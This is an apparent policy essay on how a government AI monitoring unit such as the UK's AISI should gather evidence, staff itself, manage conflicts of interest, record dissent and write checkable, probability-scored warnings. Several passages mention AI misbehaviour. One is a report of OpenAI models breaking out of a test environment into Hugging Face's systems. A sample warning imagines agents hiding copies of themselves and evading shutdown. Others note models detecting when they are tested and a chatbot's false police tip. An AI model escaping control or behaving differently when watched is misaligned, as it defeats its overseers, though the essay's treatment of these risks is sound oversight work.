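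These are good reasons to keep secrets from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from a government unit with security-cleared staff. Such a unit could still leak secrets, or its government could pass them to a domestic competitor. A law that lets the unit demand evidence should therefore forbid the government from using that evidence for any other purpose. Within those limits, the unit should not let companies veto what it publishes. It can let them request cuts, decide on each request itself and mark every cut with the reason. It should always be free to publish its overall conclusion and say how far that conclusion rests on unpublished evidence.

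Legislators may need to see material that is withheld from the public. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, raised the redactions with Prime Minister Burnham on 30 November, and Burnham answered that he had been talking directly to the companies, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company. A less confrontational option is for the unit to give each full report to a few security-cleared members of parliament from different parties, who can check whether the published version summarises it fairly.

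### Insiders

Employees can tell a unit about a test the company skipped or a result it left out of a report, but they may know only their own team's work or have a grievance. The Commons committee handled this well on 13 October 2026. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials.

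A dispute is harder to judge when the company has dismissed the employee. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who has been working with an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says the real reason was that they had warned about an unsafe model.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who handle secrets carelessly, and researchers who work with an outside evaluator may honestly think a disclosure is part of their job. Written rules would make such cases easier to judge. An agreement between a developer and a monitoring body should specify which staff may answer the body's questions, what they may show it and how they can contact it without their manager's knowledge. If the company then dismisses one of them, the monitoring body should be able to see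 the reasons.

Contracts can also silence people who have left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms. California's law now protects employees who work on the most serious AI risks when they report a danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. In August 2026 the EU extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. The Commons committee considers protection in the UK insufficient. British law protects whistleblowers more readily when they report to a body on an official list than when they go to a newspaper, so any AI monitoring body should be on that list.

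### Public data

A unit doesn't need permission to study models that anyone can download, and it can test them for as long as it likes. It can also collect reports from people whom AI has harmed, which developers can't redact. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and some of the rise may come from people looking harder for it. The Philadelphia police had Claude's false tip from July, apparently without knowing that an AI had written it.

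Public measurements of what models can do tend to lag behind the companies' own. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. Adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to defend. A unit that relied only on public data would have had less reason to warn its government in the autumn of 2026.

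## Staffing the unit and protecting dissent

Test results and incident reports are only useful if someone on the staff has the skills to recognise a problem in them and is willing to write it down. Writing it down is easier for someone whose contract is not about to run out and who is not hoping to work for the company involved.

### The mix of skills

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, about half of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. The rest worked on policy, operations and national security. Technical staff can find things that a company's own documents would not reveal. The Star described four of them using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax.

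Other dangers can be found only by studying people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of them at AISI, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with chatbots. The chatbots shifted people's opinions, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A unit staffed only by engineers would probably not have run this experiment.

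Economists seem to be scarcer at AISI. The Civil Service Commission's half-yearly list, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), includes 15 senior AISI appointments. Two of the job titles mention society and none mentions economics. The list covers only one kind of appointment, so there may be economists elsewhere in the institute. Without economists, a unit could show that a model writes good software but not know whether companies had stopped hiring young programmers.

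Policy staff know which decisions are coming, when a finding could still affect them, and which findings a minister will dislike. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI asks for pragmatists who track "what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". That is good advice for most research, but an unwelcome warning may not affect any decision for years. The testers should therefore write and sign their finding before policy staff add the implications. Policy staff could then ask for clearer wording but not change the result or the testers' stated confidence in it.

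Security vetting also limits which staff can see intelligence. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the usual clearance requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A tester who has just moved to the UK may discover that a model helps with a weapon but not be allowed to see the intelligence on who is trying to build one. Someone with both the clearance and the technical knowledge has to connect the test result to the intelligence.

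### Contracts and pay

The law requires the British civil service to hire on merit through fair and open competition. Stuart (2024), the head of the Civil Service Commission, reminded departments that the commission can allow exceptions, initially for up to two years. AISI asked for an exception because people who apply to AI companies often start work within a week. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI can fill certain types of post without asking permission each time, as long as candidates pass technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors the appointments and publishes the senior ones.

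All 15 senior appointments on the 2025 list were 24-month temporary posts. At the German parliament's office, someone in such a post could leave before a typical study was ready, but AISI's tests are much quicker. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. Renewal is a bigger problem, because a tester with four months left may hesitate to hand an awkward result to the manager who decides whether to extend the contract. The unit could settle renewals six months before a contract ends, include someone from outside the team on the panel, and keep some testers in permanent posts.

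A secondee from a university can be blunt about the government because they have a job to go back to. A secondee from an AI company has a conflict of interest in judging that company or its competitors, and should not work on either. Contractors want the next contract, but they also have their own reputations to protect. Ashton Carter, whose paper on missile defence caused the US Office of Technology Assessment so much trouble, was an outsider hired to write it.

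AISI pays most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. In *Cyber Security researcher*, Tech Nation's advert for an AISI job, more than half of the top-level pay is a "technical talent allowance" added to an ordinary civil service salary. Many recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". The pay gap makes it harder to find people who can spot a danger. It probably also selects people who already worry a lot about AI, which could lead to false alarms. People on a tour of duty will need another job afterwards, quite possibly at a company they have tested.

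Economists have measured that last temptation in other fields. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be weaker. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the US financial markets regulator. On average, those who later left for private law firms had pursued companies harder, apparently to show their skill, although some groups showed signs of leniency.

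Visibility may explain the difference. Opposing lawyers notice how hard a government lawyer fights, but hardly anyone notices when an examiner grants one patent too easily. AISI keeps much of its research private, which makes its testers' position more like that of the patent examiners. If it published more of its methods and results, testers could impress future employers by being thorough.

### Who chooses the head

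Two equal leaders run AISI. The director handles policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer handles the science, so the person who answers for a finding does not also have to keep ministers happy. According to the June advert, the director should be able to hold "difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". The advert gave an expected term of three years, which is not contractual.

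The official in charge of filling the vacancy was Oliver Ilott, the science department's director general for emerging technology and AI and a former director of AISI. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* listed both maximising opportunities and managing risks in the job description for his post. Civil Service World also reported that the government chose him in August to lead the AI Taskforce. Few people know better what AISI needs, but candidates for the director's job would have had good reason to sound helpful about growth, which is another reason to require a parliamentary committee's consent.

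Long vacancies make this worse. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Ilott at AISI. Beaumont was still interim director in May 2026. An interim head who wants the permanent job is in much the same position as a tester waiting for a renewal. By November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the warning letter that the prime minister published, so this way of appointing people can still produce leaders willing to deliver bad news.

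As AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung split the week between the institute and Downing Street, according to the government notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Since September 2026, Leung has been AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The Taskforce now has an adviser who knows what AISI's tests have found, so ministers may hear about a system's flaws before buying it.

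Leung would have a conflict of interest as AISI's vice-chair if AISI later tested a system that the Taskforce had chosen on Leung's advice. A vice-chair has less control over testing than a chief technology officer, so the new arrangement is probably safer than the old one. The government could remove most of the remaining risk by keeping Leung away from AISI's drafts about Taskforce projects. It should tell staff about that rule, or they may soften a draft out of deference to a senior colleague.

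### The ARIA chair's job at Anthropic

In September 2026 a sharper conflict of interest arose at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and helped create the body that became AISI. On 2 September Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair. ARIA also holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026).

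Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister two days later and called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked how the government was protecting ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, where the person steps out of the affected decisions. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

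ARIA and Anthropic had a serious defence. The department responsible for ARIA had reviewed the conflict and agreed safeguards, and Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in or sight of its commercial talks with ARIA. Nobody alleged that Clifford had acted improperly. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told the committee in a reply that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and had applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. The safeguards included recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

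McDonald did not say when recusal is insufficient, but the rules for Clifford's last two months suggest an answer. They barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic while Clifford remained chair. The department evidently thought that recusal was not enough and that ARIA had to avoid the decision. Clifford also had to judge whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with the ARIA role.

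Three fairly simple rules would have settled the matter in advance:

- *Declarations.* A board member or employee tells the unit as soon as job talks with an AI company become serious, and the unit publishes the conflict once the person accepts. The public learned of Clifford's plans about a month after officials did.
- *Recusal.* This works when a conflict touches only a few decisions. A tester who used to work at Google can skip Google's models. A chair who has to step aside whenever AI comes up can't do the job.
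- *Waiting periods.* Senior people leave the unit some months before they start at a company that it tests, funds or buys from.

Clifford planned no gap, though British officials already weigh such gaps for former ministers and advisers. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted these moves, wrote an *Advice letter* about Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, who was also joining Anthropic. It counted in his favour that more than eleven months and a change of government had passed. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months when he took a job there. In its *Advice letter* to him, the committee noted that it was still hard to show that everything he had known was out of date, and attached importance to his promise not to advise on UK policy.

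Scrutiny of ARIA then moved to a different committee, which now oversees ARIA's parent department. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that Onwurah's committee was due to return to covering only the Government Office for Science because the government had closed the science department. The change resulted from the reorganisation and was not a punishment, but the members who knew the case best were no longer formally responsible for it.

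### Why not keep industry people out?

A unit that refused anyone with ties to AI companies would lose much of its expertise. The Civil Service Commission accepted that AISI needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government. Leung previously led a team at OpenAI, and AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. People like them know how developers train models and which shortcuts to look for.

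But industry experience also narrows what people notice. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that "a dose of groupthink" was one reason safety teams inside companies stick to a fairly narrow set of strategies. Irving had shared the companies' view when leaving DeepMind but later called it "a bad take". A unit therefore needs both people from industry and people who have never worked in it.

Staff should also have to sell any shares in AI companies when they join, because nobody with a large financial stake should be judging whether a model is safe to release. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. On those figures, $10,000 of early shares might have become about $2 million, before dilution from later share issues.

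Six months is a long time in AI, so a strict waiting period might also put good people off joining. The unit could pay leavers during the wait. Six months at AISI's top technical rate is £72,500, so ten such leavers a year would cost £725,000, or roughly 1 percent of AISI's annual budget. The rule could also be narrower for junior staff, allowing them to start immediately in jobs unrelated to the unit.

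### Groupthink before Covid

People who have passed every conflict-of-interest check can still agree with each other too easily. In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the groupthink behind the government's focus on influenza. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, and advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, admitted to the inquiry he had been part of the groupthink.

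The government had evidence against the common view. In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in an exercise called Alice. They concluded that they needed a plan for choosing between quarantine and self-monitoring, and wanted to learn from South Korea's experience. The lessons did little to change pandemic preparations, and the report on the exercise became public only in 2021.

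The inquiry recommended that the UK's four governments use red teams to challenge their plans for emergencies. These teams would attack the governments' own evidence and advice, rather than a model as in AI testing. The inquiry wanted members from outside government and the civil service, where people have less reason to worry about promotion.

### Assigned and sincere critics

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in 1990 and found that the method worked better than relying on a single expert recommendation. But several later studies found it works less well than real disagreement. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member seemed to believe a minority view with groups in which that member was openly playing a role. The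 apparently sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested about 200 employees and managers on a business decision. Groups whose members already agreed looked mostly for information that supported their view. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more.

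The experiments were short exercises among people whose careers did not depend on the outcome. In an office, a sincere dissenter's career may suffer for years, while an assigned critic has permission to object. The experiments are still a good reason to choose critics who actually disagree. If most of a unit's staff think a model is dangerous, the critic should be someone who has publicly argued that such warnings are overblown.

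An organization that appoints official critics may still ignore warnings from other staff. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. In July 2023, an analyst elsewhere in military intelligence warned that Hamas was training for an attack much like one in a captured plan. A colonel brushed off the warning, The New York Times reported, and Hamas attacked that October.

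### Recording disagreement and answering it

A unit can print minority views in its reports. In October 2002 a secret US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the text. Energy Department specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges, doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The public version mentioned only that some specialists had doubts about the tubes, and did not reveal that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. The inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no restarted programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. An AI unit should publish the same minority view that ministers receive and state what expertise lies behind it. It should also keep these notes short, or cautious staff will attach one to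 every finding.

Some dissent is about a decision rather than a report. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send messages to the department's senior leaders. The policy planning staff has to reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and the rules forbid reprisals. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The warning reached the secretary of state, but the Taliban took the city in mid-August.

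Rules can't fully protect people when leaders are hostile. In 2017 about 1,000 officials signed a dissent message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. An AI unit's dissent channel should therefore reach its board and a parliamentary committee as well as its director, much as company employees need a way to contact the unit without going through their managers. Each year the unit could publish the number of dissents and how many received a reply on time. If the number fell to zero, the committee would know to ask whether staff agreed or were afraid to dissent.

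Outsiders can also check a unit's conclusions, as three reviewers did for Carter's paper. AISI will have trouble finding reviewers with no connection to it, because its Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams around the world. The UK's flooding project created the same difficulty. AISI should look for reviewers who have not received its funding for several years, and include some from abroad. Each year, they should also use the raw records to re-examine a few tests that led to no warning, because a finding that the staff decided not to write down will not appear in any draft.

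## Writing warnings that can be checked

Vague wording is safer for someone who puts a danger in writing. In July 2026 Charlie Maynard, a member of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, read ministers a sentence from the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which AISI had helped to write: "AI could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention." Maynard asked what a proportionate response would be. According to the transcript in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that this was "a pretty low-probability scenario" but that the impact was high enough to take it seriously.

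Nobody can ever mark either statement wrong. "Could" fits any outcome, and "low" might mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. US intelligence analysts ran into the same problem in 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

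### Rewriting a vague warning

A warning that people can check later needs six parts: the event, the date, the probability, the evidence, what would change the estimate, and the decision it bears on. The sentence that Maynard read out gives only a rough outline of the event. It is also hard to rewrite directly, because no one would survive to confirm a prediction of human extinction. A unit can instead warn of an earlier, smaller event that would make the catastrophe more likely. In the example below, every detail is invented except the break-in at Hugging Face.

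| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent keeps running for seven days on computers outside its developer's control, after the developer has tried to stop it. Three named outside experts decide doubtful cases. |
| Date | By 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 10 percent if the government takes no new action |
| Evidence | For: in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Against: in the unit's own tests, no agent has kept a copy of itself running for more than a day. |
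| What would change the estimate | Up to 25 percent if an agent in a test hides a working copy of itself. Down to 4 percent if the largest cloud companies start checking who is behind every big account. |
| Decision | Whether the Treasury should spend £20 million in the next budget on a team that finds and shuts down such agents |

The new warning covers much less than the old one, and the unit should explain in a sentence how the smaller event relates to the larger fear. But a minister can act on it or refuse to, and in January 2028 anyone can check what happened.

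Many scientists dislike putting a number on such an event, because 10 percent suggests a precision that nobody has. The unit can give a range, such as 5 to 20 percent. If it leaves the number out, the uncertainty remains and each reader can supply a different figure. A dark scenario like those the Seville institute helped to write is useful for explaining how the harm would come about, but a minister cannot tell from it how likely the harm is.

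The wording of the event needs the most care because forecasters regularly get it wrong. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed a prediction that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. The result was ambiguous because AI agents had by then proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that the agents could write up the work without help. A separate survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped the category a few months later, which voided the question, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A unit should therefore avoid defining an event by a company's own rating.

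Even the answer to a clear question can be reported misleadingly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. These are different, because someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most will not. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

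### When to act on a warning

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the £20 million team would avoid a loss of £1 billion. If the government does nothing, its average loss is £1 billion multiplied by the probability of the event. That loss equals the cost of the team when the probability is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 percent, so the warning is worth acting on at any higher probability. The experts' whole range, from 5 to 20 percent, is above that threshold, so their disagreement does not affect the decision in this case. If the team would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold would double to 4 percent.

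The unit has its own interests. Suppose that ministers and newspapers hurt it three times as much for a false alarm as for a miss. If the harm from a miss is 1 and the probability of the event is *p*, the expected harm to the unit is 3 × (1 − *p*) from a warning and *p* from silence. Silence is less harmful to the unit until *p* reaches 75 percent. A unit that protects itself will therefore keep quiet about such dangers between 2 and 75 percent, although the government wants to hear about them.

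Punishing false alarms also hurts units that are doing their job well. If a unit gives 20 independent warnings at 10 percent each, and every probability is right, there is still about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) that none of the events happens and the unit seems to have been wrong 20 times. That chance is higher if the warnings all depend on the same assumption, such as fast progress in robotics.

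A long run of warnings about events that don't happen is still some evidence that the unit exaggerates. If the true probability of each event were only 1 percent, there would be about an 82 percent chance that none of 20 events happened. A minister who initially thought the unit equally likely to be accurate or exaggerating tenfold should now think exaggeration nearly seven times as likely as accuracy. That would justify asking harder questions about the next warning, but it would be a poor reason to close the unit, because acting on 20 accurate warnings would cost £400 million and avoid £2 billion of losses on average.

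### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts, and forecasters still use it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose 2 of the 20 events in the example happen. Each of the 18 events that don't happen adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each of the 2 that do adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total is 1.80, so the unit's score is 1.80 ÷ 20 = 0.09.

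Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One who believes an event has a 10 percent chance can expect to score 0.09 by saying so, about 0.096 by saying 2 percent and 0.13 by saying 30 percent. But understating the risk of unlikely events worsens the score only slightly. A rival unit that gave all 20 events a probability of zero would score 0.10, almost as good as 0.09, and a government that believed it would have lost £2 billion. An evaluator should therefore calculate both the unit's score and what following its advice would have cost or saved.

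*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives scores of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and about 0.121 for the general public on one set of questions. These scores are of little use for judging forecasts on a different set, because a forecaster can get a good score by answering easy questions. Someone outside the unit should therefore choose some of the questions.

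### Indicators fixed in advance

A unit doesn't have to argue for every warning from scratch. It can announce in advance that it will raise an alarm if a certain measurement passes a certain level. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which came out in January, shows how far a government can go towards this without quite doing it. Officials reviewed the evidence on AI and jobs and listed six groups of indicators to monitor:

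- what AI can do, such as the length of the tasks it completes alone
- how many firms and people use it
- how jobs and job adverts are changing
- which regions and age groups gain or lose
- employment, productivity, wages and tax revenue
- new kinds of job

The officials called their examples "illustrative" and set no level for any of them. They planned to publish updates, but "subject to agreement across government", so a department that disliked the figures could delay an update.

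Officials had worrying figures in January. McKinsey had found that UK job adverts fell by 38 percent between 2022 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 21 percent in the least exposed. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming had fallen by 44 percent in 2024. But officials listed reasons for doubt. Interest rates rose at about the same time and hit many of the same industries. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53 percent of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. In another study, adverts in exposed occupations fell behind after ChatGPT appeared but recovered after about 20 months.

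For every 100 adverts in 2022, 62 remained three years later in the exposed occupations and 79 in the others. The exposed group had therefore fallen about 22 percent behind, or roughly 8 percent a year. An alarm set at 5 percent a year would have gone off and one set at 10 percent would not, so anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the data could also choose the result.

Later data are no clearer. Business Quarter's *ONS data reveals declining UK job mobility* (2026) reports that employers' monthly hiring rate was 3.3 percent in February 2026, down 0.8 points since 2018, and that young workers had lost the most opportunities to change jobs. An alarm based on hiring might well have gone off, but fewer people were also leaving their jobs, which looks more like general caution than replacement by machines. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job website, found that UK job adverts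 were stable at about 27 percent below their pre-pandemic level, with few signs that job losses were accelerating, so an alarm based on job losses probably would not have gone off. The government had not set a trigger, so none of these figures could have prompted an official warning.

In November 2026 a member of parliament asked how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), that it was "actively monitoring" the impact and had given another £23 million to a new AI Economics Institute, but it gave no figure that would trigger action by ministers.

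Australia has a more definite plan. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), sets out indicators and a schedule for monitoring them. The department uses the official labour force survey and an index of online vacancies, and combines simple statistics with modelling, which may help to separate AI's effects from those of the wider economy. DEWR's *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026) explicitly states that the aim is to monitor current developments, not to forecast.

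A British version could compare entry-level adverts in the most and least exposed occupations every quarter. If the exposed group fell more than 5 percent behind in a year, the unit would have to publish an explanation within a month. Before choosing 5 percent, its staff should test the rule on data from 2010 to 2021, when generative AI could not have been the cause, to see how often it would have given a false alarm.

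### The International AI Safety Report

Many disagreements about AI are too broad for a single indicator. The largest official attempt to summarise them is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel for the second edition, published in February 2026, and AISI provided part of the secretariat. The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The report contains no policy recommendations.

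*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) starts from the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. The report therefore describes how strong the evidence is for each risk and lists the gaps in it. Where experts disagree, it reports both views instead of a compromise between them. For example, AI specialists gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two, while superforecasters gave 8 percent.

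Bengio and colleagues found "little expert consensus" on where AI will be in 2030. They used four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Across the scenarios, AI in 2030 ranges from a fast but unreliable assistant to a match for human workers at nearly all mental tasks. They call all four plausible and give none a probability. This reflects the disagreement fairly, but it lets a minister plan for whichever scenario costs least. The UN's climate panel has partly solved this problem with a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent.

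Governments may not welcome some of the findings. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested. This is awkward for the UK, whose policy on advanced AI relies heavily on such tests. Companies' safety measures remain mostly voluntary. There are signs that demand for early-career workers is falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, although total employment has not changed.

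Their findings on open models, which anyone can download, are also inconvenient for Narayan, who told the Commons committee in July that Britain should capture in AI some of the opportunity that open-source software had created. Developers cannot recall an open model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026), an industry association's summary, highlights the related finding that only 3 percent of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards.

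The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and leaves the broader concerns to other bodies such as the UN's scientific panel. That is a reasonable division of labour, but bad news on those subjects now has to come from other sources.

A few of the forecasts in the 2026 edition can already be checked. Experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving 55 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2027. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Bengio and colleagues also calculated that, if the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours with 80 percent reliability by 2027. A model reached that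 reliability in May 2026 on tasks of just over three hours.

### How well people have predicted AI progress

These errors were typical. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted a range of developments, and by 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table adds forecasts from Epoch AI's review of a 2025 survey, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and from Todd.

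| Question | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3 percent, experts 8.6 percent | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40 percent | 40.7 percent | Epoch AI |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | 62 percent | 82 percent | Epoch AI |
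| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, at the end of 2025 | 88 percent | 80.9 percent | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem in 2025 | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent | Epoch AI |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
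| When will AI solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem? | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years | Todd |

People mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, were among those who expected the slowest progress. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. A unit that dismissed their forecasts as sales talk would have done worse than one that added a few months to them.

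The 2025 survey was more accurate than most. Its 421 participants were mainly young AI professionals who already expected fast progress, and their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five tests. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated AI revenue by nearly half, underestimated how much models could help people make biological weapons, and greatly overestimated public concern. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. A unit should therefore forecast what AI can do separately from what it will do to society, because errors in one do not reliably predict errors in the other.

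Moving every forecast earlier because of this record would also be a mistake. In the same 2022 tournament, people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. A simple rule that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. The unit can print that trend next to its own estimate and explain any difference. Taking the median of several people's forecasts also improved accuracy considerably.

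AI can now provide another cheap check. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots and found no statistically significant difference between the teams. Unlike civil servants, bots don't risk their careers by forecasting bad news. But the companies that build the underlying models have a stake in how questions about AI risk are answered, so a unit should use bots built on several companies' models and keep their answers separate from its own.

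### What scores can't measure

Scores work best on questions that resolve soon and often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The worst dangers happen less often. Suppose a unit gives 100 unrelated dangers a probability of 1 percent each. The chance that none of them happens is 37 percent if the unit is right, and still 13 percent if the true probability of each is 2 percent. So even if none of the 100 dangers happened, that record would not show whether their probabilities were above or below the 2 percent threshold.

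In the 2022 tournament, people who were accurate about the next few years did not differ consistently from inaccurate ones in their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So a unit's score for forecasting next year's benchmark results shows that it is careful and honest about evidence, but does little to show whether it is right about extinction.

Scoring is also hard when people act on a warning and the harm never comes. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers before the year 2000, and little went wrong. Countries such as Italy, which had spent much less, also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted. But those countries may have benefited from fixes that software makers had developed for everyone. A unit can make it easier to compare acting with not acting by stating two probabilities, for example 10 percent if the government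 does nothing and 3 percent if it funds the £20 million team. Only one of the two can be tested, but having stated both, the unit can't later claim that every quiet year proves its advice was good.

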